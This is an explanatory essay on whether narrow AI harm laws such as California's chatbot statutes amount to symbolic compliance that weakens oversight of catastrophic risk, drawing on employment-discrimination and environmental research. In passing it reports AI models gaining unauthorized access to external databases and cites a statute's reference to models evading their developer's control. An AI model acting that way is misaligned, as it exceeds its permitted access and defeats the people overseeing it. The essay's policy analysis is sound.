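# Can narrow AI harm rules become symbolic compliance and crowd out oversight of catastrophic risk?

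## The question, the two kinds of AI rule and the argument in five premises

AI law in the United States consists largely of state statutes, most of which each deal with one kind of harm. Curl and Rozenshtein report in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They sort the harms these laws address into six groups, which include deepfakes, biased hiring software, psychological harm and security threats, and note that the press calls all of these laws "AI legislation".

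Two kinds of AI law matter here. A narrow harm rule addresses one defined harm to users or consumers from an AI product, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. A catastrophic-risk rule addresses mass-casualty or billion-dollar harms from the most capable models, whatever the product. It usually applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

One worry about narrow harm rules is that an AI company can obey them cheaply, cite its compliance as proof that it is safe, and so face weaker oversight of catastrophic risk. The opposite view is that narrow rules create the regulators, auditors and political alliances that catastrophic-risk rules will need. Both are causal claims that are hard to establish.

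### Two California laws of autumn 2025

California enacted one law of each kind within two weeks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, on October 13. The enacted texts, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a bill tracker's copy of the frontier law, differ on almost every point:

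| | SB 243 (narrow harm rule) | SB 53 (catastrophic-risk rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any operator who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, whatever its size | Frontier developers: anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" and owe more |
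| Main duties | Disclose that the chatbot is AI where a reasonable person would be misled; maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content; for known minors, remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content | All: report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; do not retaliate against whistleblowers. Large: write, follow and review each year a framework for managing catastrophic risk |
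| What they must publish | Details of the protocol; a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All: a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large: the framework, and summaries of risk assessments |
| Regular reports to the state | From July 2027, a yearly report to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data | Large: confidential summaries of risk from internal use of models, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services |
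| Who enforces | Injured people, through private lawsuits | The Attorney General; employees can sue over retaliation |
| Cost of a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees; a court can also order a change of conduct | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers |

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies adapted to the user and can meet social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots that only handle customer service, office work or technical help. The statute's central duty is that an operator may not let its chatbot talk to anyone unless it maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but the operator decides most of its other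 contents. Each year the operator will give the state the number of referrals and a description of its protocols, and the statute allows the report to include nothing else. A high number of referrals could mean a vigilant system or many distressed users, and the state would have trouble telling which from the report alone.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

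The large developer then writes its own rules for managing that risk. Its framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds it uses, the security of its model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves) and the use of models inside the company. The statute does not set the thresholds. The Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework, which gives a cautious legal department some reason to keep the framework vague.

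A narrow rule can still be strict, because "narrow" describes only the harm the rule targets. California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, replaces SB 243's duties toward known minors with a much stricter chapter on child safety, most of which takes effect in July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot, limit a child's chats by default to two hours a day, and later submit to independent audits. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other US state requires both a comprehensive child-risk assessment and independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. SB 1119 is still a narrow harm rule because all its tests concern what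 happens to a child who uses a companion chatbot.

### Obeying SB 243 while training a more capable model

Suppose a company runs a popular companion chatbot and is also training a successor model with 10^27 operations, ten times the SB 53 threshold. It puts up the notices, maintains the protocol, reminds teenagers to take breaks and files its yearly count of referrals. These steps fully comply with SB 243 but have no effect on the training run. SB 243 applies to a person who makes a chatbot platform available to users, so it doesn't cover a model that only the company's own engineers can use. After release, the company would have to provide the same notices and maintain the same protocol whether or not the new model could help someone design a pathogen.

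SB 53 does cover this training run, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts one of that size, and a large developer's framework must address internal use. But SB 243 also covers cases that SB 53 does not. A start-up that rents access to another company's model for its companion app must comply with SB 243 but not SB 53. And if a chatbot encourages one teenager's suicide, that death falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophe, which requires more than 50 victims.

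SB 243's closing section makes its duties cumulative, so a company that complies must still obey every other law that applies to it. SB 53 contains a similar clause. If SB 243 weakens oversight of catastrophic risk, it must therefore do so through something other than its legal effect, such as the company's reputation, its allocation of staff, or the bargains legislators strike over other bills.

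### The five premises

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, makes part of the argument through a short story. A safety researcher at an AI company wants to examine a new model's unexplored capabilities, but her manager keeps her working to satisfy a regulator whose approval the company needs before launch. The regulator objects that the model is slightly worse at recognizing faces with tattoos or piercings. The essay offers this invented story as an archetype. It illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that the mechanism operates.

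Two terms help in stating the argument exactly. A symbolic structure is an office, policy, procedure or document that signals attention to a law, whether or not it changes conduct. Symbolic compliance means meeting a law through symbolic structures that leave the regulated conduct or harm largely unchanged. The argument then runs:

1. Companies can satisfy narrow harm rules with visible structures that change little.
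2. Legislators, courts, customers or the public accept those structures as proof that the company is safe in general.
3. This acceptance reduces company effort, public demand or legal room for catastrophic-risk oversight.
4. Without the narrow rules, that oversight would be stronger.
5. That oversight, once adopted, would restrain dangerous capabilities.

The conclusion is that narrow harm rules, through symbolic compliance, leave people more exposed to catastrophe than they would be without those rules.

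Even if premise 1 is false and self-harm protocols do prevent self-harm, the rule might still draw staff away from catastrophic risk. This is roughly what happens in the forum story, where the work on face recognition improves the model a little. That would be crowding out without symbolic compliance, and the remedy would be more safety staff, whereas symbolic compliance calls for better measurement of results.

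Premise 2 moves from one harm to safety in general. A parent who trusts a chatbot's crisis protocol need not conclude anything about biological weapons, and if people keep the two apart, an empty protocol is only a failure of child protection. Curl and Rozenshtein give a reason to fear that people will not keep them apart. News reports describe both Colorado's law on biased automated decisions and SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, and a lawmaker who reads them might suppose that a single AI bill is enough. This is a conjecture, and there is some evidence against it from California. In an April 2026 press release from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026), six months after SB 243 became law, legislators demanded stronger protection for children from chatbots and complained that no platform had yet been held accountable for its failures. The first chatbot law had plainly not satisfied them.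 But they were demanding more protection against the same harm, so this is weak evidence about whether they want catastrophic-risk rules.

Premise 3 offers three ways that narrow rules could crowd out oversight of catastrophic risk, and the argument needs only one of them. Safety staff might spend their time on the narrow rule. Voters might feel that the government has dealt with AI. Or a legislature might trade a narrow protection for preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides lower-level law and can block stricter rules on other subjects. Each requires different evidence, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

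Premise 5 depends on which law the narrow rule displaces, so a claim that narrow rules crowd out oversight should specify the kind of oversight. No California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, as Moses points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). SB 53 requires disclosure, and its supporters defend it on that ground. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a way to generate evidence for later policy and write that it should not be the final chapter. If a narrow rule displaced a law like SB 53, the public would lose some published frameworks and incident reports, which could restrain a developer indirectly by embarrassing it or by informing a later, stricter law. Displacing SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have been a greater loss, because it would have required developers of the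 most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down, to test them for safety and to undergo annual third-party audits.

Because the conclusion needs every premise, moderate doubts add up. For example, someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about 33 percent, since 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33. A reader who finds each premise plausible can easily be too confident in the conclusion.

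### The counterfactual problem

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. A narrow rule could reduce public demand for catastrophic-risk oversight but also increase the number of competent auditors, and the second effect could be larger. Or demand could fall without making any difference, because a governor would have vetoed the stronger bill anyway.

Premise 4 is about the net effect of a narrow rule on catastrophic-risk oversight. Let S(1) be the strength of that oversight in a state that has the rule, and S(0) its strength in the same state, at the same date, without the rule. Crowding out means that S(1) is less than S(0). Because California has SB 243, we can observe S(1) there but can only estimate S(0), and every argument for or against premise 4 depends on that estimate.

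California has a fairly weak frontier AI law, SB 53, but its chatbot law, SB 243, was enacted too late for its passage to explain that weakness. Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a year before SB 243 became law. SB 53 then lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), and Newsom signed it two weeks before he signed SB 243. The veto and the lobbying explain the weakness of SB 53 well enough. The order of signatures doesn't rule out an effect from SB 243, however, because the two bills went through the same legislative session and could have influenced each other before either became law. SB 243 could also be holding back laws that California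 would otherwise have passed since.

People who favour narrow rules can make the same mistake in reverse. In September 2026, less than a year after SB 243, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up new AI audit laws and to draft recommendations on mandatory verification and kill switches for AI models. By then, as Singer and colleagues note, AI models had gained unauthorized access to external databases. That was reason enough for a governor to act, so the timing doesn't show that SB 243 led to the broader order.

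Comparing states can also mislead. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) reports that New York regulated companion chatbots before California did. New York later enacted a frontier law, and Illinois has enacted one too. A legislature keen to regulate AI will tend to pass both kinds of law, so the two would appear together even if neither affected the other.

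Better evidence tests the supposed mechanism more directly. In an experiment, researchers can tell some people about a narrow rule, leave others uninformed, and ask both groups how much they want catastrophic-risk oversight. A company's records could show whether its safety researchers changed tasks when a rule took effect. Successive drafts of a bill can show that legislators traded one provision for another. Each of these methods estimates one contribution to the gap between S(1) and S(0), and someone still has to judge how much the other contributions matter.

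### The capacity-building claim

The rival claim is that S(1) is greater than S(0), meaning that a narrow rule makes broader oversight stronger or brings it about sooner, through agencies, data, skills or political alliances. This claim depends on as many premises as the argument it opposes. The narrow rule has to create something that lasts and is useful against catastrophic risk, and someone has to use it for that purpose. It must also be something the state would not have built without the rule, which is the same counterfactual problem with the sign reversed. Finally, the claim shares premise 5, because stronger oversight is worth building only if it restrains something.

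Some capacities are much more useful than others. The counts of crisis referrals that the Office of Suicide Prevention will start to receive in 2027 will not help the Office of Emergency Services judge whether a model can assist with a nerve agent. Auditing looks more promising. California enacted two general AI audit laws in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts among the most discussed bills of the session. AB 1405 creates a register for anyone who conducts AI audits and sets standards for their independence. SB 1119 contains two alternative versions of its section on child safety audits. One sets its own rules on auditors' independence and competence, and would have applied only if AB 1405 had failed. The other omits those rules, presumably because AB 1405 supplies them. Auditors who check chatbots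 for child safety will therefore be subject to the same set of rules as those who check frontier models.

This institution is shared only on paper. As Moses notes, neither audit law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. Skill at checking parental controls may also be of little use in checking for dangerous capabilities.

The two claims contradict each other only if both describe the net effect of the same rule at the same date, so both can be right about different parts of the effect or about different dates. A chatbot law might take up a legislature's attention for a session but also produce auditors who work under a frontier law five years later. Because AI capabilities are advancing so fast, the length of that delay could matter more than the law's eventual net effect.

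### Two neighbouring questions

Whether narrow harm rules are worth having for their own sake is a separate question from whether they crowd out oversight of catastrophic risk. Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot, testified for SB 243 at several hearings. When it passed, she said in a press release from the Office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, "Finally, there is a law that requires companies to protect their users". SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, as Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). If such laws prevent deaths like these, that is a strong reason to have them, even if they also do some damage to catastrophic-risk oversight. A legislature would then have to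 weigh that damage against the deaths prevented or, better, design the law to avoid it. A chatbot law could also fail to help children without crowding out any oversight of catastrophic risk.

The argument also does not depend on ranking near-term harms below catastrophic ones, because all five premises are causal claims. A person who thinks a teenager's death from a chatbot's encouragement is as urgent as the risk of an engineered pandemic can accept all five, and would then want both kinds of law written so that neither weakens the other. Someone who cares about little except extinction can consistently reject premise 2 and campaign for SB 243.

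## Legal endogeneity: how employers came to define compliance with civil rights law

American employment law is the best-documented precedent for premise 1, the claim that companies can satisfy a law with visible structures that change little. Congress banned job discrimination in 1964 but left employers to work out what compliance required, much as California lets chatbot operators decide most of what goes into a self-harm protocol. Employers responded with policies, offices and complaint procedures. Over the following decades, federal judges increasingly treated these structures as a sign that an employer had not discriminated. The sociologist Lauren Edelman (1955–2023) called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that regulated organizations shape the meaning of the law that governs them because courts and agencies adopt the organizations' own idea of compliance.

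"Endogenous" means coming from inside. If Edelman is right, companies supply part of the content of the laws that govern them. That makes symbolic compliance hard to detect, because a company that has helped to set a standard will usually meet it.

*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) sets out the full theory. Its chapters cover, in order, ambiguous law, how professionals frame it, the spread of symbolic structures, and judges' deference to those structures. An employer's grievance procedure can illustrate each step.

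### From Title VII to a grievance procedure

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it does not clearly define discrimination. An employer reading it in 1964 could not tell whether it outlawed a hiring test that black applicants failed more often than white ones. Krieger, Best and Edelman point out in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) that no federal equal employment opportunity statute explicitly requires employers to adopt any particular structure.

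A hypothetical manufacturer in the early 1970s has a few thousand workers, and its managers don't know which of their practices are illegal. Changing how foremen hire and promote would be expensive and unpopular with the foremen. A grievance procedure would cost much less. It lets a worker who thinks she lost a promotion because of her sex complain to the personnel department, which investigates and reports to a senior manager. The procedure resembles a court, so it looks like something a fair employer would have. Whether it makes promotions fairer depends on who hears the complaints, whether that person can overrule a foreman, and whether workers dare to complain.

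Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, studied how formal protections of this kind spread through American workplaces. The study used event-history analysis, which estimates the chance that an organization without a grievance procedure will adopt one in a given year. Researchers can then see whether that chance rises after a new law or differs between kinds of organization. Edelman's 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, used a national survey of 346 organizations to model how they created such symbols of compliance and how these became standard. According to Krieger and colleagues' account of this research, antidiscrimination offices, grievance procedures and formal personnel rules became widely accepted in the first few decades after the civil rights laws of the 1960s.

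The sociologists Dobbin and Sutton found the same pattern for a wider set of laws in *The Strength of a Weak State*. They analysed 279 organizations and found that federal law on equal opportunity, workplace safety and fringe benefits spurred them to create departments to manage compliance. As these departments became normal, middle managers stopped linking them to the law and began to defend them on economic grounds. All of these studies trace when organizations adopted offices and procedures, so they show that the law changed how companies organized themselves, but they don't show whether discrimination fell.

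Personnel managers and employment lawyers spread the new structures among firms. Lawyers and personnel managers at other companies tell the manufacturer's personnel manager that a grievance procedure will protect the company in court. She and the lawyers have little reason to doubt this, since the procedure brings her department staff and status, and the lawyers earn fees for advising on it.

Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger examined this belief in a 1999 article on grievance procedures, using the same survey as the 1992 study. They called it a rational myth, a belief about the sensible way to respond to a law, which people accept without evidence that the response works. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), the notes to a podcast episode on Edelman's research, describes how employers used grievance procedures to protect themselves from liability, whether or not the procedures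 reduced discrimination. A rational myth can become true because people act on it. Once most reputable employers have a grievance procedure, a judge may come to think that a reasonable employer has one. But courts can also reject the myth and hold an employer liable despite its procedure.

### What happens to a complaint

Suppose a machinist at the manufacturer complains that her foreman passes over women for promotion. The man who handles her complaint works for the company and wants the dispute to end quietly. He treats it as a clash of personalities, moves her to another shift and sends the foreman on a communication course. That might settle a quarrel humanely, but nobody has decided whether the foreman discriminated, and he will still be there when the next woman wants a promotion.

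Managers recast legal rights as management problems, a process Edelman calls managerialization. Krieger and colleagues point to corporate diversity programmes, in which managers reframed racism and sexism as personality conflicts or poor communication. Managers also broadened diversity to include differences such as style of dress, which diluted the law's original aim.

The grievance procedure also affects which disputes reach court. Some employees take it as proof that their employer obeys the law. Others conclude that challenging a decision that went through formal steps would cost too much. Krieger and colleagues suggest that lawyers may also discourage an employee from suing for sexual harassment if she hasn't used the internal procedure, because they think this weakens her case. Disputes that end in these ways produce no published opinion, so a study of opinions will miss them.

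### How judges treated the structures

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested how judges respond when an employer sued for discrimination points to structures such as a grievance procedure. It used a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. The researchers searched a legal database and found about 51,000 district and appeals court opinions under five civil rights statutes. They put these in date order and took every fiftieth, replacing any that did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then coded how the judges had treated 45 types of structure, from antidiscrimination policies to layoff plans. Krieger and colleagues later used the same opinions to study who won.

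A judge defers, in the researchers' sense, by using a structure as evidence of nondiscrimination without examining whether it is adequate, or while ignoring strong evidence that it is not. They coded three forms of this:

- The judge never considers adequacy. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination and noted that the employee had not used the hospital's grievance procedure. The personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless".
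- The judge calls a structure adequate but recites facts that show it was not. In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1988), the employer had chosen whom to lay off with a rating system, which it had gone back and changed. The court dismissed that fact as irrelevant.
- The judge admits that a structure is deficient and relies on it anyway.

The researchers coded an opinion as not deferring if it showed even brief scrutiny, whichever side won. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), the company said that its rule against employing relatives had stopped it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The court examined the rule, found that the company had not applied it to many men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the woman.

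Deference rose over time. In the district courts, judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. The researchers found no deference in appeals court opinions before 1980, but found it in almost 30 percent of them by the mid-1990s. Part of this rise may reflect the spread of the structures, since judges can defer to a structure such as a grievance procedure only if the employer has one.

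Krieger and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, because they counted even minimal scrutiny as scrutiny. But the figures could also be too high, because judges mostly rule on the arguments the parties make. If an employee's lawyer never challenged the grievance procedure, the judge may have said nothing about its quality for that reason alone.

Employees were less likely to win when judges deferred to their employers' structures. Employees won at least something in 43 percent of the cases. Krieger and colleagues estimated how each structure changed an employee's odds of winning something, meaning the chance of winning something divided by the chance of winning nothing. They adjusted for factors including the type of court, the year, the legal claims, and the employee's race, sex and occupation. Each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the odds by about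 two-thirds, which would lower a 43 percent chance to about 20 percent. A structure that the judge examined and found adequate cut the odds by about 70 percent, so an unexamined structure helped the employer in court almost as much as one found adequate.

A grievance procedure may not have influenced the ruling, since a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention it only to justify the decision. Krieger and colleagues concede that written opinions can't settle this, but they give two reasons to think such justification is not the full explanation.

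Adjusting for judges' ideology did not change the association between deference to employers' compliance structures and employees losing their cases, so conservative judges looking for an excuse do not account for it. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. By the study's estimates, each structure a judge deferred to cut an employee's odds of winning by about 80 percent if the judge was clearly liberal, and by about half if the judge was clearly conservative.

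Their other reason concerns summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. When an employer requests summary judgment, the judge may not draw inferences against the employee, and treating a policy as evidence of fair treatment is such an inference. In the 450 opinions on such requests where the employee alleged intentional discrimination, the association was as strong as in the full sample. The researchers think it unlikely that so many judges broke the rule on purpose, and conclude that deference is mostly a mental shortcut that judges do not notice.

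Neither argument deals with weak cases. If an employee has little evidence, a judge will probably rule for the employer without needing to examine the grievance procedure closely. The study doesn't measure the strength of the evidence, so it can't rule this out, and deference may affect who wins less than the estimates suggest. Krieger and colleagues reply that their theory holds whichever way the causation runs, because employers and their lawyers read opinions in which a company had a procedure and won, and learn that an ineffective procedure will protect them. That reply is sound with respect to employers' beliefs, but relying on it means giving up the claim that deference causes employees to lose.

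These findings are also relevant to premise 2, which holds that people accept a company's structures as proof that it is safe in general. The judges had to decide a narrower question, whether the employer had discriminated, but Krieger and colleagues think they did so through a broad judgement of the employer's character. On this account, judges assumed that employers with formal structures are rational and fair, and inferred that an employer with such structures would not discriminate. Judges also drew this inference from employee handbooks and disciplinary rules, which have no special connection with race or sex.

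Experiments by Kaiser and colleagues in 2013, which Krieger and colleagues cite, are consistent with this. White people and men who read that a hypothetical company had diversity structures saw it as fair to minorities and women, even when they also read facts showing that it had disadvantaged these groups. If observers judge a company's character in this way, one visible structure could lead them to trust it on unrelated matters. But neither study tested this. In both, people misjudged the harm that the structures were supposed to prevent.

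### Deference becomes doctrine

In harassment law, the Supreme Court made the employer's grievance procedure part of the legal test. It took up the question in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), where a bank argued that its policy and grievance procedure protected it because the employee had never used them. The Court found the procedure relevant but said that merely having one did not protect the bank, especially since this one apparently required the employee to complain first to the supervisor she was accusing.

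Two decisions of June 1998, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, turned this into a defence with fixed parts. It applies when a supervisor has harassed an employee but has not fired, demoted or otherwise formally penalized her. The employer escapes liability if it proves two things:

1. It took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
2. The employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaint procedure or to avoid the harm in some other way.

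The manufacturer's grievance procedure now helps to prove the first part of its legal defense. If a worker was too frightened to use the procedure, the fact that they didn't use it may prove the second part.

The Court required more than the existence of a procedure. Boca Raton lost because it had never distributed its harassment policy to the lifeguards, including Faragher, and because the policy did not assure employees that they could bypass a harassing supervisor. Lower courts were sometimes less demanding. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's policy told the employee to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The Supreme Court had twice objected to much the same reporting rule. The policy also did not protect her from retaliation. The trial court acknowledged the reporting problem but found for the employer, writing that "the law is very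 clear that any reasonable policy will do". Krieger and colleagues use the case as an example of a judge deferring to a structure despite knowing that it is deficient.

These decisions can't explain most of the rise in deference, because they came only 18 months before the sample ends. Edelman and colleagues also found more deference in cases about intentional discrimination than in harassment cases, although the Supreme Court had made procedures relevant specifically to harassment. One possible reason is that the parties argue about a procedure's quality when there is an explicit test, while in other cases judges give the procedure weight without examining it. If so, writing a structure into the law could sometimes reduce deference.

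*Faragher* and *Ellerth* can also be explained without legal endogeneity. The justices may have rewarded complaint procedures because they wanted employers to prevent harassment, rather than because employers' existing practices had shaped their thinking. Both explanations can be true, since a judge who wants prevention will look to existing practice for ways to achieve it. Whether such procedures work matters more to employees than why the justices rewarded them.

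### Which structures changed who became a manager

In their 2006 article *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly tested whether the share of women and black employees in management grew after a workplace adopted any of several common diversity measures. They combined federal workforce reports from 708 private workplaces for 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had adopted each measure.

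Structures that made someone responsible for results, such as a diversity manager, a task force or an affirmative action plan, led to the broadest gains. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. Diversity training, and evaluations that graded managers on diversity, had the least effect. Krieger and colleagues cite the study to support the claim that many common structures are ineffective, and add that some may even harm minority groups.

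This result supports Edelman's theory in that employers kept paying for training that did little for its intended goal. It also limits the theory, because offices and plans made a difference even though the theory treats such structures as likely symbols. Kalev and her co-authors also found that training, mentoring and networking had better effects in workplaces that had made someone responsible. The same course could therefore be nearly useless in one firm and useful in another, and an outsider comparing lists of the firms' policies could easily miss the difference.

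One limit of the study is that employers chose which measures to adopt, and a firm that appoints a diversity manager may already have decided to promote more women. The study also measured the make-up of management, which is easier to count than discrimination but isn't the same thing. A firm could promote more black employees to management while a foreman kept passing over women. Still, a critic of symbolic compliance should want these figures, because they compare each structure with a result.

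### The conditions the theory needs

Not every law leads to symbolic compliance. A haulage firm, for example, can't answer a speeding ticket by pointing to its road safety policy. Edelman's 1992 article, as Talking About Organizations summarizes it, named three features of a law that leave organizations to work out what compliance means: the law is ambiguous, it regulates procedures, and its enforcement is weak. These features explain why employers create compliance structures. To explain why courts then accept those structures, and why bad ones survive, the theory needs conditions beyond the text of the statute, and the evidence points to three.

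Title VII did not define discrimination, so nobody could say that a grievance procedure was the wrong response. If the statute had listed the hiring practices it banned, the manufacturer could have complied by dropping them. Court decisions can make a law less ambiguous over time, but if judges take their idea of compliance from employers, those decisions will clarify the law in employers' favour.

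**The outcome has no clear measure.** A judge cannot observe why a foreman passed over the machinist, so she looks for signs, and a formal procedure is easy to find. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer to employers' procedures when the legal theory depended on something a judge could not observe, and when plaintiffs had little clout. Countable targets seem to have the opposite effect. Krieger and colleagues cite agreements between employers and the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, the agency that polices discrimination by federal contractors. These agreements set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, and they increased the number of both groups in management. But a judge can't use a target for the whole workforce to determine whether one foreman treated one woman unfairly, so a regulator can sometimes measure the outcome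 of a law when a court cannot.

Personnel managers, lawyers and consultants tell employers what the law requires, and all of them benefit if the answer is a new procedure. Employment lawyers told their clients that compliance structures would protect them, and lawyers who defended employers then made the same argument to judges. These advisers would presumably have recommended something else if their pay had depended on results, such as the number of women promoted.

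None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so the list explains a single well-studied case, with support from some comparisons within it. Title VII met all three conditions fairly well. We don't know their relative importance or what happens when a law meets only two.

### Power, politics and symbols that turn substantive

A 2019 symposium on Edelman's work raised objections about power, political economy and when symbolic compliance becomes substantive. The evidence from courts and workplaces can be used to argue each objection.

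A sceptic can say that employers win because they are rich and go to court often, regardless of what judges think of grievance procedures. A large company can settle the cases it would lose and fight the ones it would win, so precedents that favour employers accumulate. Edelman and colleagues' finding about plaintiffs without clout fits this account. A defender of the theory can reply that powerful employers win partly through their procedures. Krieger and colleagues adjusted for whether employees had the backing of a class action, a government agency, a public interest law firm or a union, and judges' deference to employers' procedures was still associated with employees losing. They could not adjust for settlements, and most complaints of discrimination never lead to a judicial opinion.

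The objection from political economy is that Edelman's account starts too late, with a law that was already ambiguous and weakly enforced. If business lobbying kept the statute vague and the enforcement agency weak, then symbolic structures are a late result of a contest that employers had already won in Congress. The strong association among liberal judges counts against a simple version of this objection, in which conservative appointments explain everything. It doesn't count against the version about lobbying, because the study begins after Congress had acted. As a reform, better training for judges might reduce deference, but it would not fix a law that legislators had deliberately left without substance.

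The theory has most trouble explaining when symbols turn substantive, because a grievance procedure can start as a gesture and later acquire real authority. Dobbin and Sutton's research suggests that this may begin when managers defend an antidiscrimination department as good business. The department then no longer depends on the threat of a lawsuit, and its staff have careers to build. They might use that security to press for fairer promotions or, as managerialization would predict, to smooth over complaints. In the workplace data, the structures that came with responsibility for a result worked better.

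The court data suggest that outside scrutiny matters too. When a judge examined a structure and found it inadequate, the employee's odds of winning something rose almost seventyfold, enough to raise a 43 percent chance to about 98 percent. This is partly because a judge who calls a procedure a sham is already likely to rule for the employee. Even so, whether a bad procedure helps or hurts an employer depends on how closely the judge examines it. In the sample, judges deferred to about as many structures as they scrutinized.

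## Symbolic and substantive compliance in environmental regulation

Pollution is easier to measure than discrimination, so researchers can check whether emissions fell more at companies that made an environmental commitment than at companies that didn't. This tests premise 1, that compliance can be mostly for show, more directly than the employment research could. Most of the evidence comes from voluntary programmes, and companies that choose to join one may differ from companies that the law requires to comply. Some of these programmes changed companies' emissions and others apparently did not.

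### No Smoking signs and two kinds of decoupling

Much of the research on symbolic compliance, including Edelman's, builds on *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). Meyer and Rowan distinguished an organization's formal structure, meaning its offices, policies and programmes, from the daily work of its people. They argued that organizations adopt many parts of that structure because courts, insurers and the public expect them, whether or not those parts help with the work. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a building's owner needs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces it.

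Strictly enforcing every formal rule would disrupt work and expose how often people ignored the rules. Organizations therefore let their formal structure differ from what they actually do, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers leave decisions to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraud. They suggested that staff who trust one another's good faith may keep the work running better than close inspection would. When an organization responds to a law with rules it does not enforce, the result is symbolic compliance.

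Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that researchers had concentrated on policy-practice decoupling and neglected means-ends decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out, as when people smoke under a no-smoking sign. In means-ends decoupling, the organization carries out the policy, but the policy does little for the goal it is supposed to serve. For example, a building's owner might treat the sign as the building's fire protection, and everyone might obey it, but the building could still burn down because of faulty wiring.

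Bromley and Powell consider means-ends decoupling the more common and consequential of the two today, because demands for transparency push organizations to do what their policies say. They also expect it to divert resources from core goals, as organizations monitor activities whose effects are unclear. Such a diversion would be one way for premise 3 to hold in an AI company.

The two problems need different remedies. An inspector who can fine smokers will fix the policy-practice decoupling. But enforcing the smoking rule more strictly won't make the wiring safe, which requires a rule about wiring.

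Rules designed to stop companies from only pretending to comply can make a standard less effective at achieving its goals, Wijen (2014) argues in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, which considers voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade. To prevent pretence, standard setters write concrete, uniform rules that an auditor can check. Such rules can work badly where problems have many interacting causes and local conditions differ. Fairtrade's ban on child labour is easy to state, but some small farmers said that enforcing it could reduce a family's income and so its children's chances of going to school. Wijen's argument is conceptual, so it shows how the trade-off could arise but not how often it does. SB 243's break reminders may be a mild case. A court can easily establish whether a chatbot reminded a child every three hours, but the reminder may do little for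 a child in distress.

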